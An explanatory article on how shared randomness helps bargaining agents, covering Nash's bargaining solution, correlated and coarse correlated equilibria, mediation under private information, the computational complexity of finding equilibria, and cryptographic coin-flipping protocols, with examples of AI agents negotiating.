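# Shared Randomness in Bargaining Between Artificial Agents

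## Why would two bargaining agents agree to a lottery?

In game theory, bargaining occurs when two or more parties can all gain from an agreement but want different ones. A buyer and a seller both want the sale but disagree over the price, and they can often settle on a figure in between. Two heirs may both want an estate settled, but each wants the house. If no compromise is possible, they can still agree to toss a coin for it.

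A lottery over outcomes is an agreement in which the parties fix a probability for each of several outcomes and let a random draw pick one. The simplest example is a coin toss. Both parties have to go by the same draw. Ideally, both see it and neither can predict or influence it. Game theorists call such a random value public randomness. The theory is much older than the computer programs that now negotiate for some people and firms.

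### Nash's bargaining problem

The standard model comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which considers two people who can collaborate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. Nash explicitly idealised them as highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed of each other's tastes.

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. For payoffs, Nash used the utilities that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had introduced a few years earlier. A person's utility function gives a higher number to whatever that person prefers, and the utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Under this rule, called expected utility, a gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise has utility p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B). Nash's example was a Mr. Smith who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will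 bring him either a Buick or a Cadillac. If the Buick has a utility of 6 for him and the Cadillac 10, the toss has a utility of 8. The scale is arbitrary, because multiplying all of Mr. Smith's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the preferences they describe. A utility of 10 for one person and 5 for another therefore does not mean that the first is twice as happy.

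Each possible agreement is a point on a graph with one bargainer's utility on each axis. These points make up the feasible set. One of them is the disagreement point, which gives the utility each bargainer gets if they reach no agreement. Nash set it at zero for both.

Nash then assumed that the feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Without lotteries, two heirs bargaining over one house have only two separate points, "you get it" and "I get it", with nothing between them. Lotteries fill the gap. If one agreement gives the pair utilities (a₁, a₂) and another gives (b₁, b₂), then a draw that picks the first with probability p gives them p·a₁ + (1 − p)·b₁ and p·a₂ + (1 − p)·b₂. As p rises from 0 to 1, this point moves along the line from the second agreement to the first. Nash remarked that a fair bargain might be an agreement "to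 use a probability method to decide who is to gain". De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, explains that this argument requires bargainers who can agree on lotteries and whose utilities are linear in the probabilities. An agent that values gambles by some other rule may not regard the points on that line as available.

Nash then set three requirements for choosing a single agreement from the feasible set. First, no other available agreement can be better for both bargainers, which is a form of Pareto optimality (an outcome is Pareto optimal if no one can do better without someone else doing worse). Second, the bargainers must gain equally in a perfectly symmetric situation. Third, removing agreements they would not have chosen anyway must not change their choice. The only rule that meets all three requirements is to choose the point that maximizes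 the product of the two bargainers' utility gains over the disagreement point. The proof uses the convexity of the feasible set to guarantee that there is only one such point.

De Clippel objects that Nash's theory considers only the utilities of the possible outcomes. Two risk-neutral people who can share up to four dollars can face the same problem in utilities as two people with different tastes who must divide four apples and four bananas without cutting them. Nash's theory must then treat both cases alike, although "two dollars each" is an obvious compromise and the fruit has no equally obvious division. De Clippel recovers Nash's solution in a model of actual goods that still uses lotteries over them, by also assuming that preferences about unavailable outcomes should not affect the bargain.

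### The insist-or-yield game

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a small game in which the gain from a coin flip is easy to calculate. Two players want one precious item that they cannot divide; the paper's example is custody of a child. Each player either insists or yields. If exactly one insists, that player gets the item. Otherwise neither does. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

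| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Player 1 yields** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

The usual way to work out what the players would do without a coin is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Nash introduced the concept in a one-page paper in the same year, aged twenty-one (Giocoli, 2017, *Nash Equilibrium*). Here (insist, yield) and (yield, insist) are both Nash equilibria, and both are Pareto optimal. But player 1 prefers the first and player 2 the second, and nothing in the game determines which they should play.

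The game has a third equilibrium, in which each player randomises independently. Suppose player 2 insists with probability 0.6. Player 1 then expects 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from insisting and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from yielding. Player 1 is indifferent and may as well insist with probability 0.6 too, which makes player 2 indifferent in turn. Each player expects 1.2, which is less than the 2 they would get from the worse of the two deals above. This is because they both insist 36% of the time and both yield 16% of the time, so nobody gets the item in 52% of cases.

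Sharing a fair coin keeps the two players from ever colliding. Heads means (insist, yield), tails means (yield, insist), and each player expects 2.5. If they instead randomise separately and have equal expected payoffs, each can expect at most 1.25, whatever odds they use, and they reach that maximum only when each insists exactly half the time.

A biased coin also works. If it selects (insist, yield) with probability q, player 1 expects 2 + q and player 2 expects 3 − q, so the total is always 5. Nash's rule maximizes the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point, which gives q = ½. With a disagreement point of zero, the product is 6.25 for a fair coin and 6 for either deal on its own. Without the coin, the two deals tie, so the rule does not single out either one. The fair coin also gives the largest product if the disagreement point is the 1.2 that each player could expect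 from independent play.

A payoff is individually rational for a player if it is at least as high as the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. Here that minimum is also 1.2, which either player can impose on the other by insisting with probability 0.6. The coin toss is individually rational both before the toss (ex ante), when each player expects 2.5, and after it (ex post), when the loser still gets 2. The loser in this game also has no reason to go back on the deal, since insisting against an opponent who insists gives 0, so the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. In many other games the loser would gain by reneging.

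### When no lottery is needed

People who bargain rarely toss coins, and often they don't need to. If they can split the good equally, getting half is usually at least as attractive as a 50% chance of getting all of it, and more attractive to anyone who dislikes risk.

Bargainers can also use money to share an item that can't be divided. Suppose that one unit of money is worth one unit of payoff to both players of the insist-or-yield game. If player 1 takes the item and pays player 2 half a unit, both get 2.5 for certain. Nash also considered bargaining with money, and his solution gives both bargainers the same money profit when utility is roughly linear in money over the amounts at stake.

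Even without money, two agents with enough goods to trade may not need a lottery. In Nash's example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. None of the nine items can be divided, but each can change hands or stay with its owner, which gives 512 possible swaps. One of these swaps maximises the product of the gains without a lottery. Bill gives up everything except the box and receives everything except the hat, so he gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his.

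Kalai and colleagues describe a harsher game in which two players who both fight get 2 each, but if one fights and the other relinquishes, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If they play repeatedly, they can take turns relinquishing and average about 5 each, which they can't do if they play only once.

Turn-taking is a better substitute for a lottery when the players are more patient. Economists measure patience with a discount factor δ, where a payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now. If the players of the insist-or-yield game alternate, with player 1 winning first, their average payoffs are about 2.53 and 2.47 at δ = 0.9, and 2.67 and 2.33 at δ = 0.5. Going first is an advantage, and the players can't split it any more than they can split the original prize.

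A less regular schedule removes the advantage. *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1991) restates Sylvain Sorin's result that if the one-round game has m possible combinations of actions and δ exceeds 1 − 1/m (¾ in the insist-or-yield game), then for any lottery, some fixed schedule produces exactly the same average payoffs. In each round, the agents play the combination that is furthest below its intended share so far, counting early rounds more heavily than late ones.

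The players must also want to keep to the schedule. A player who sees a long run of bad rounds ahead may prefer to deviate, even knowing that the others will retaliate. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore built the schedule from short cycles, so that at every date the payoffs still to come are close to the target. They added punishments for anyone who deviates and rewards for those who carry out the punishments. They proved that if players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs that give everyone strictly more than the individually rational minimum can arise in equilibrium without public randomness or empty threats. The proof assumes that all players have the same discount factor. With more than two players, it also assumes that the feasible payoffs vary enough to reward the others without rewarding the deviator.

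Fudenberg and Maskin noted that impatient players cannot do this, because if δ is near zero only the first round counts. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, point out that the 1991 proof gives no way to calculate how much patience is enough, and that it matters in practice whether the answer is 0.7 or 0.9999. They supply a computable bound. Yamamoto (2010), in *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games*, constructs a game in which the set of equilibrium payoffs is not convex however patient the players are, so some mixture of two equilibrium payoff pairs is not itself an equilibrium payoff. This is consistent with the theorem, because the patience the theorem requires depends on the target payoffs. But the players could achieve that mixture by tossing a coin at the outset to choose between the two equilibria.

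Turn-taking works least well as a substitute for a lottery when the players are unequally patient. Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, study an endless series of indivisible prizes, each of which goes to either a patient or an impatient player. For some pairs of discount factors, the achievable payoffs are disconnected points. For other pairs, the best payoff the impatient player can get jumps about as the patient player's share changes slightly, and finding it is computationally very hard. These problems matter because players who differ in patience have extra gains to share, since the impatient one can take more of the early prizes and the patient one more of the late ones. Salonen and Vartiainen report that Lehrer and Pauzner showed in 1999 that, with public randomness, such players can reach payoffs that no single-round lottery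 offers. Turn-taking is therefore a good substitute for a lottery between patient parties who meet often and discount the future alike, but they cannot take turns when there is only a single house or contract to allocate.

### Why the question arises for artificial agents

When two parties each send a representative with firm instructions, those instructions can conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants that must agree on one of three meeting times. One slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and the last is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, no meeting takes place. Even though the two programs can read each other's code, they may still end up with nothing if each principal is confident enough that the other's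 program will give way. The paper also mentions a lottery as one remedy for a much more serious conflict. Two parties on the brink of war over a territory could tell their delegates to accept a draw that gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had by fighting, so that they avoid the war without either side reducing its chances.

Software agents also have tools that human bargainers mostly lack. One program can inspect another's code, or make its commitments depend on the other's through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out a transaction automatically. Software can also use cryptography easily, and Kalai and colleagues note that cryptography can replace the sealed envelopes that two players might use to hold a fair draw without a mediator.

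Agents built on language models already bargain over goods that can't be divided. In September 2026, employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traded books through AI agents, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story. Each employee gave an agent a ranked list of books, and the agents pitched and bargained in a virtual marketplace. Agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books lower on their lists so that every participant would get one.

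The rules of an earlier experiment included a random draw. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of three trade coloured chips. Some groups were made up of people, 216 in total, and others of language models from 2024. One player at a time proposed a trade to the other two. If both accepted, the experimenters' software picked one of them at random to make the trade.

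## What can a shared signal achieve, and does it matter who sees it?

Both players of the insist-or-yield game can see how the coin lands. Hiding the result would gain them nothing, because every outcome the coin can select is already a Nash equilibrium and no outcome has a higher total payoff. Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that in other games, players do better if each of them sees only part of the draw. But Forges and Ray (2024) note in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* that his paper was mainly about players who base their choices on horse races, elections and other events whose probabilities they may disagree about.

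### Correlated equilibrium

A correlation device sends the players random signals, public or private, on which they can base their actions. In the simplest version, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know, then privately tells each player only their own action. The players can ignore this advice, but if each does best by following it when the other does, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

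Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, wrote this condition as a list of inequalities. Let p(j, k) be the probability that the mediator recommends action j to player 1 and action k to player 2. For every action j and every alternative q, player 1's payoffs must satisfy

Σₖ p(j, k) · [u₁(j, k) − u₁(q, k)] ≥ 0,

and the same must hold for player 2. The sum runs over every action k that player 2 may have been advised to take. Player 1 doesn't hear k, but can often infer something about it from j. Dividing the sum by the total probability of j gives the expected gain from playing j rather than q, once player 1 has heard j.

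Every Nash equilibrium passes this test. So does any average of Nash equilibria, which players can produce by tossing a public coin to choose among them.

A signal can give players information and leave them to work out what to do. In Aumann's 1974 example, a device draws A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it drew A, and player 2 learns only whether it drew C. Forges and Ray explain that any such device is equivalent to a mediator who recommends actions directly, so it is enough to study recommendations.

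Aumann's 1987 paper also gave a reason to expect correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Suppose all players start from the same probabilities for every possible state of the world, including what each of them will do, and each always chooses the best action given what they know. Aumann proved that their actions must then follow a correlated equilibrium. The common starting point is the demanding assumption, since it requires any difference in the players' beliefs to come from a difference in information.

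### The game of Chicken

Aumann illustrated the advantage of private signals with the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve ("chicken") or drive straight ("dare"). Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 chickens | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chickens** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

As in the insist-or-yield game, there are two Nash equilibria without randomising, and each player prefers a different one. But here the outcome with the highest total, in which both chicken, is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 7 instead of 6 by daring. The drivers' expected payoffs depend on what kind of signal they share:

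| Arrangement | Expected payoff for each player |
|---|---|
| Public coin decides who dares | 4.5 |
| Each randomises independently | 14/3 ≈ 4.67 |
| Private advice, three non-crash outcomes equally likely | 5 |
| Private advice, both chicken half the time | 5.25 |
| Binding agreement that both chicken | 6 |

When the drivers randomise independently, each chickens with probability ⅔. Against such an opponent, chickening yields 6 × ⅔ + 2 × ⅓ = 14/3 and daring yields 7 × ⅔ = 14/3, so neither driver gains by changing. They crash one time in nine, yet on average they do slightly better than with the public coin, which prevents every crash but never lets both drivers chicken.

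A mediator can choose among the three non-crash outcomes with equal probability and advise each driver privately. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "chicken", so obeying yields 7 and disobeying yields 6. A driver who hears "chicken" thinks the other is equally likely to chicken or dare. Obeying then yields ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4 on average, while daring yields ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore follow the advice, and each expects (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.

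The mediator can do better by having both drivers chicken more often. If this happens with probability x, and the two outcomes in which exactly one driver dares share the remaining probability equally, each driver expects 4.5 + 1.5x. Obeying is best for a driver who hears "chicken" only if 6x + (1 − x) ≥ 7x, which means x ≤ ½. At x = ½ each driver expects 5.25, the most that any correlated equilibrium can give both of them. But a driver who hears "chicken" now expects 14/3 from either action, so daring becomes better if that driver suspects the other is even slightly more likely to chicken. With the device that gives each driver 5, obeying "chicken" is better than daring by half a point.

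If the mediator announced both pieces of advice aloud, neither device would work. Whenever both drivers were advised to chicken, each would know that the other was about to swerve, and would dare. The same reasoning applies to any game played once without enforcement. Once everyone has seen the same signal, the players' remaining uncertainty is about each other's independent randomising, so they can only settle on a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A public signal can determine which equilibrium they play, so their expected payoffs are an average of Nash payoffs. In Chicken, no such average gives the two drivers more than 28/3 (about 9.33) in total, while the private devices give them totals of 10 and 10.5.

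Secrecy matters less when the players already have good equilibria to choose from. *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* (Barakbayeva, Cai and colleagues) describes two drivers at an intersection who get 1 for crossing, 0 for waiting and −100 each for a crash. A traffic light solves their problem even though a driver who sees green can infer that the other light is red, because that driver would cross anyway. Private advice is also harder to produce than a public draw, and the paper uses cryptography to produce it without a mediator. *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (Hubáček and Yeo) instead makes the advice public and uses deposits from the players to hold them to outcomes such as the one that pays 6 each in Chicken.

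In the laboratory experiments that Forges and Ray review, a large majority of subjects followed a mediator's advice when invited to, although it is hard to tell which of several possible reasons they had.

### Committing before the draw

In a correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to obey after hearing their advice. Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed a weaker requirement in 1978, now called coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player must decide before the draw whether to commit to the device. Those who commit have to play whatever it selects. Anyone who declines picks an action without learning anything about the draw. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if each player prefers to commit when the others do. For player 1 and every fixed action q, the condition is

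Σⱼ Σₖ p(j, k) · [u₁(j, k) − u₁(q, k)] ≥ 0.

The terms are the same as before, but the sum now also runs over player 1's own recommendations, so a good recommendation can make up for a bad one.

Forges and Ray explain the difference with a game of Moulin and Vial's:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

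Top always gives player 1 more than Bottom, and Left always gives player 2 more than Centre. Once the players rule out Bottom and Centre, Top is always best for player 1 and Left is always best for player 2. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore (Top, Left), which gives each player 3.

Suppose a device instead picks (Top, Left), (Middle, Centre) or (Bottom, Right) with equal probability. Each player expects (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. If the players could hear their advice privately before deciding whether to follow it, the scheme would fail. On hearing "Bottom", player 1 would know that player 2 was about to play Right, and would switch to Top to get 4 instead of 2. But if both players must decide before hearing the advice, both commit to following it. Neither could get more than 8/3 by opting out, which player 1 would get by always playing Top or always playing Middle. *Improving Nash by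 coarse correlation* (2014) identifies a class of two-player games in which coarse correlation improves on Nash payoffs and ordinary correlation cannot.

It adds nothing in Chicken because each player has only two actions. Opting out to play "dare" changes a player's action only when the advice would have been "chicken", so the two conditions are the same.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, interpret coarse correlation as delegation to an intermediary, such as a platform or an AI agent, that acts for the players but can't punish anyone who opts out. They compare this with an intermediary that can direct everyone else to act against a player who opts out. This second intermediary can implement any distribution whose expected payoffs are individually rational. In Chicken, the individually rational minimum is 2, which a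 driver can secure by always swerving, so the intermediary could have both drivers swerve every time.

The power to punish makes the most difference in the prisoner's dilemma. In Aumann's version, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player 0. If a fair coin decided who defects alone, each would expect 3, more than from mutual cooperation. But each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so the player chosen to cooperate will defect instead. Asking both to commit in advance to following the coin doesn't help either, because a player who opts out and defects expects ½ × 6 + ½ × 1 = 3.5 rather than 3. The plan works if the other player is certain to defect when someone opts out, since opting out then yields at most 1.

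Outcomes that benefit the players may harm everyone else. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg are mainly concerned with cartels, bidding rings and pricing platforms, and they look for games in which an intermediary cannot help the players. In many two-player contests for a prize, for example, the contestants would like to agree to put in less effort. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that, in broad classes of such contests, any Nash equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by switching to another action is the only coarse correlated equilibrium.

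### How much a signal is worth

In *On the Value of Correlation*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012) measured the gain from private advice by dividing the players' highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium by their highest total in any Nash equilibrium. They called this ratio the mediation value. In Chicken it is 10.5 ÷ 9⅓, or 1.125. Their enforcement value divides the highest total that anyone could impose by the highest total in any correlated equilibrium. In Chicken this is 12 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.14.

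For games with two players, two actions each and no negative payoffs, Ashlagi and colleagues proved that the mediation value can't exceed 4/3. Games similar to Chicken can come arbitrarily close to this limit. If one player gets a third action, or a third player with two actions joins, the limit disappears. For any factor, there is then some game in which private advice multiplies the total payoff by at least that much.

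That statement is about extreme cases, and in other games a shared signal cannot improve the outcome. Forges and Ray list several, including two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Another is a standard model of competing firms with linear demand and constant costs, where the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium.

Ashlagi and colleagues also studied players who each choose one of several facilities, such as roads, and whose payoffs depend on how many others choose the same one. If facilities never improve with crowding, correlation can't raise the total payoff with two players, but it can with three. Suppose one road gives 24 to a lone user, 12 each to two users and nothing to three, while the other always gives each user 8. The best Nash equilibrium puts two players on the first road, for a total of 32. A mediator can raise the expected total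 to 36 by choosing at random among the six arrangements that use both roads. A player sent to the second road has no reason to disobey, because staying gives 8 and switching gives an expected 8, with a ⅔ chance of sharing the first road with one other player and a ⅓ chance of finding both others there.

These ratios depend on where the utility scale puts its zero, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every payoff in Chicken changes nobody's incentives but lowers the mediation value from 1.125 to about 1.04. Adding up payoffs also assumes that one player's points are worth as much as another's, an assumption that Nash's bargaining theory deliberately avoided. A safer claim is that private advice makes some payoff pairs available that are better for both players than the Nash equilibrium they would otherwise play.

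### Finding the best device

For a game written out as a table of payoffs, the best correlated equilibrium is easy to compute. The incentive conditions are linear in the probabilities, as are the requirements that the probabilities be non-negative and add up to one. Maximising the total payoff is therefore a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. Finding the best Nash equilibrium is much harder. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) notes that deciding whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium whose total payoff is above a given value is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

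The size of the table becomes a problem when there are many players or rounds, because it can grow exponentially. *Finding any nontrivial coarse correlated equilibrium is hard* studies games with many players that can be described much more briefly than by the full table. In these games, even finding a coarse correlated equilibrium with a total payoff strictly better than that of the worst such equilibrium is NP-hard in general, although efficient approximate methods exist for some types of game.

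Cheval and colleagues found that the usual ranking of correlated and Nash equilibria by computational difficulty reverses in games where players take turns. If a mediator gives each player a complete plan at the start, deciding whether some correlated equilibrium exceeds a given total payoff is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The same question about Nash equilibria belongs to a class that is no harder and probably easier. In some of these games, the best mediator must draw from an exponentially long list of plans. If the mediator instead gives advice at each decision, the problem drops to NP-complete.

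Finding any correlated equilibrium, even a bad one, can also be hard. In *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) studied games in which each player chooses from a region bounded by linear constraints, which is a compact way to describe very large sets of strategies. Finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium of such a game is exactly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. It is still unknown whether the problem is this hard for turn-taking games when the mediator hands out complete plans. In *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) proved that it is no harder, and that it is just as hard if the mediator may use only a fairly short list of plans. The researchers derived these results interactively with the language model GPT Astra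 6.2.

Two agents choosing among a dozen possible deals can compute their best device almost instantly. Large groups of agents, or agents with long sequences of moves, may have to settle for a device that is good enough.

### Mediators and private information

So far the players have known each other's payoffs. Bargainers often don't, and a mediator can then help by controlling what each learns about the other. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, model two countries that dispute something worth 1. War reduces its value to θ. Each country is strong with probability q and weak otherwise, and only that country knows which. Equally matched countries each expect half of what is left after a war, while a strong country expects a larger share, p, against a weak one.

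Take θ = 0.8, p = 0.75 and q = 0.4. If two equally matched countries fight, each gets 0.4. If a strong country fights a weak one, the strong country gets 0.6 and the weak one gets 0.2. A strong country that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from fighting, so it rejects an equal split of 0.5. If an equal split were the only offer, the two countries would fight whenever at least one was strong, or 64% of the time.

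The countries could instead talk directly. Each announces whether it is strong or weak, and a public random draw then decides whether the talks produce a proposal or collapse into war. A weak country is tempted to claim to be strong, because a strong country has to be offered 0.6 when it faces a weak one. The only way to deter this is to make claiming strength carry a risk of war. With these numbers, talks must collapse five times out of six when both countries claim to be strong, and the overall chance of war is 13.3%.

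A mediator who hears each country in private can reduce this to 10%, with the following rules:

- If both countries are weak, the mediator proposes an equal split.
- If one is strong and one weak, the mediator proposes 0.6 for the strong country three-quarters of the time and an equal split otherwise.
- If both are strong, the mediator proposes an equal split 37.5% of the time. Otherwise the mediator quits and they fight.

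A strong country that is offered half can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Under these rules the two are equally likely, so it expects ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.5 from fighting and has no reason to refuse. A weak country that tells the truth now gets 0.425 on average against a strong opponent, instead of 0.4. Bluffing also yields less, so less war is needed to deter it.

Hörner and colleagues proved that, in their model, a mediator who can only make suggestions prevents war exactly as often as an arbitrator who can impose a settlement. In this example, an arbitrator would always give the strong country 0.575 against a weak one. If the strong country were free to fight, it would reject that amount, because it would know its opponent was weak. The mediator gives it the same amount on average by sometimes suggesting 0.6 and sometimes 0.5.

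Direct talks do just as well as mediation when strong countries are rare enough and war is not too costly. Hörner and colleagues compared mediation only with simple talks, in which the countries speak at the same time and meet once or twice. Mediation may also be no better than talking if the mediator can't commit to walking away when both sides claim to be strong, even though a further proposal might prevent that war. The type of secret matters too. Hörner and colleagues point out that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for private mediation in a model where each side's secret is its own cost of fighting, which doesn't affect what its opponent would gain from a war.

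### Coordinating on noisy estimates

Agents that want exactly the same thing have no reason to hide a signal from each other, but they may still need one. *Buridan's ass in coordination games* (jessicata, 2018), a post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, gives an example in which two players each choose X or Y. If both choose X, they get 1 each. If both choose Y, they get u each, where u lies between 0 and 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing.

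If both players could see u exactly, they would do best to choose Y whenever u is at least 1. Suppose instead that each sees only a separate estimate that may be off by up to ε. When u is close to 1, one estimate may fall just below 1 and the other just above, so the players choose differently and get nothing. Randomising independently doesn't solve this. Because the estimates are noisy, a player's probability of choosing Y changes smoothly as u rises, even if the player uses a sharp threshold. So either the player makes a poor choice at one end of the range, or at some u the player chooses Y exactly half the time. At that u, the players match only half the time, whatever the other one does. Every pair of independent strategies therefore falls at least 0.5 short of the best possible payoff for some value of u.

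A shared random number R between 0 and 1 almost removes the problem. Each player computes a threshold that rises gradually with their estimate, and chooses Y if R falls below it. With ε = 0.01, the threshold is (estimate − 0.9)/0.2. The two estimates differ by at most 0.02, so the thresholds differ by at most 0.1, and the players choose differently only when R lands between them, which happens at most 10% of the time. In general, the expected loss is at most 2√ε + ε for every u. This bound is 0.21 when ε = 0.01 and about 0.02 when ε = 0.0001.

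Readers of the post disagreed about how much of this is due to randomness. The guarantee has to hold for the worst possible u, as if an adversary chose it, and one commenter argued that the random number helps only because this imagined adversary can't see it. The post acknowledges that two players who agree on how likely each value of u is don't need a random number, since they can agree on a rule that does well on average. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the commenter that people usually can't write down the true probabilities, so a rule that works without them is still valuable.

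### Randomness that only some players share

Some games have a real adversary, and a shared signal is useful only if that adversary can't see it. In *Dicey Games*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) consider a team of three, Ada, Bertrand and Claude, playing against an opponent called the Devil. All four say "heads" or "tails" at the same time, and the team wins if all four match. The Devil knows the team's strategy but not its dice rolls.

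If the three randomise separately, they win with probability 1/8. If only two of them share a die, they win with probability 1/4. If all three see the same die, they can always agree with one another, and they win with probability 1/2.

The difficult case is when each pair shares a die that the third member can't see, so each player sees two of the three dice. The best rule is to say "heads" only if both numbers are at least some threshold α. All three then say "heads" when every die is at least α, which has probability (1 − α)³. They all say "tails" when at least two dice are below α, which has probability 3α² − 2α³. The Devil will pick whichever is less likely, so the team makes the two outcomes equally likely by setting α at about 0.347. It then wins about 27.8% of the time, slightly more than the 25% it could get by using one die.

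Brice and colleagues proved that simple threshold rules of this kind are enough in every such game, and that each die needs at most one fewer threshold than the opponent has actions. But the exact thresholds can take exponentially many digits to write down. Brice and colleagues also studied how a team should distribute a limited number of dice among its members.

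## How can agents draw lots without a trusted third party?

Two agents that have agreed to toss a coin still need someone to toss it. If player 1 tosses it and reports the result, player 2 has to trust that report. The agents could ask a mediator or use a service that publishes random numbers, but then both have to trust an outsider. Alternatively, each can contribute its own randomness.

### Combining two choices

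A jointly controlled lottery is a draw that combines a random choice from each party. Kalai and colleagues use one to settle the insist-or-yield game. Both players sign a contract, and each seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope. They play (insist, yield) if the numbers match and (yield, insist) if they don't. If either player chooses 1 or 2 with equal probability, the chance of a match is 50% whatever the other writes, and each player's expected payoff is 2.5. The draw is therefore fair even if only one player randomizes this way. Each has a good reason to do so, because a player who always wrote 1 would lose every time to an opponent who had noticed.

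The same method works for other odds. Suppose each player picks a digit from 0 to 9, and the result is the last digit of the sum. If player 1's digit is equally likely to be any of the ten, so is the result, whatever player 2 picks. For a 70:30 lottery, player 1 gets the item on 0 to 6 and player 2 gets it on 7 to 9. For arbitrary odds, Kalai and colleagues have each player name a number between 0 and 1 and use the fractional part of the sum.

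This method fails if one player sees the other's number before choosing. Envelopes prevent that, but two programs exchanging messages over a network have to take turns, so the second could see the first's number. They need a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It must be hiding, meaning that the receiver can't work out the value inside, and binding, meaning that the sender can't change it later.

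Kalai and colleagues mention a simple alternative to the envelope, in which each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. If factoring large numbers is hard, the other player can't tell which, but the player who made the number can prove which it is by revealing the factors. The commitment is perfectly binding because the number has only one prime factorisation.

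Anyone can copy a published number without opening it, unlike a paper envelope. If player 2 publishes first, player 1 can publish the same number, wait for player 2 to reveal the factors, and then repeat them. The two numbers always match, so player 1 always gets the item. An older protocol avoids this problem because only one party commits and the other answers openly.

### Tossing a coin by telephone

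Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a newly divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car by flipping a coin over the phone. Bob doesn't want to call heads and then hear Alice say it came up tails, because he can't see the coin.

The simplest solution uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x). Bob guesses whether x is even or odd, and Alice then reveals x. This is fair only if f(x) gives Bob no clue at all about whether x is even, and Blum warned that functions that secure might not exist. He therefore used a function that guarantees Bob's ignorance.

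That function is squaring, with only the remainder kept after division by a number n. It also involves the Jacobi symbol, a value of +1 or −1 that anyone can compute quickly from x and n. The protocol has four steps:

1. Bob picks two large primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. He sends Alice their product, n, and keeps the primes secret.
2. Alice commits. She picks a random number x below n, squares it, divides by n and sends Bob the remainder.
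3. Bob replies with a guess at the symbol of x, either +1 or −1.
4. Alice reveals x. Bob squares it to check that it matches what she sent, then computes its symbol. If he guessed right, the coin is heads.

Take n = 21, the product of 3 and 7, and suppose Alice picks 2 and sends 4. The numbers below 21 whose squares leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 21 are 2, 5, 16 and 19. The symbol is −1 for 2 and 19, and +1 for 5 and 16. Bob knows the factors, so he can list all four numbers, but he has no better than an even chance of guessing Alice's symbol.

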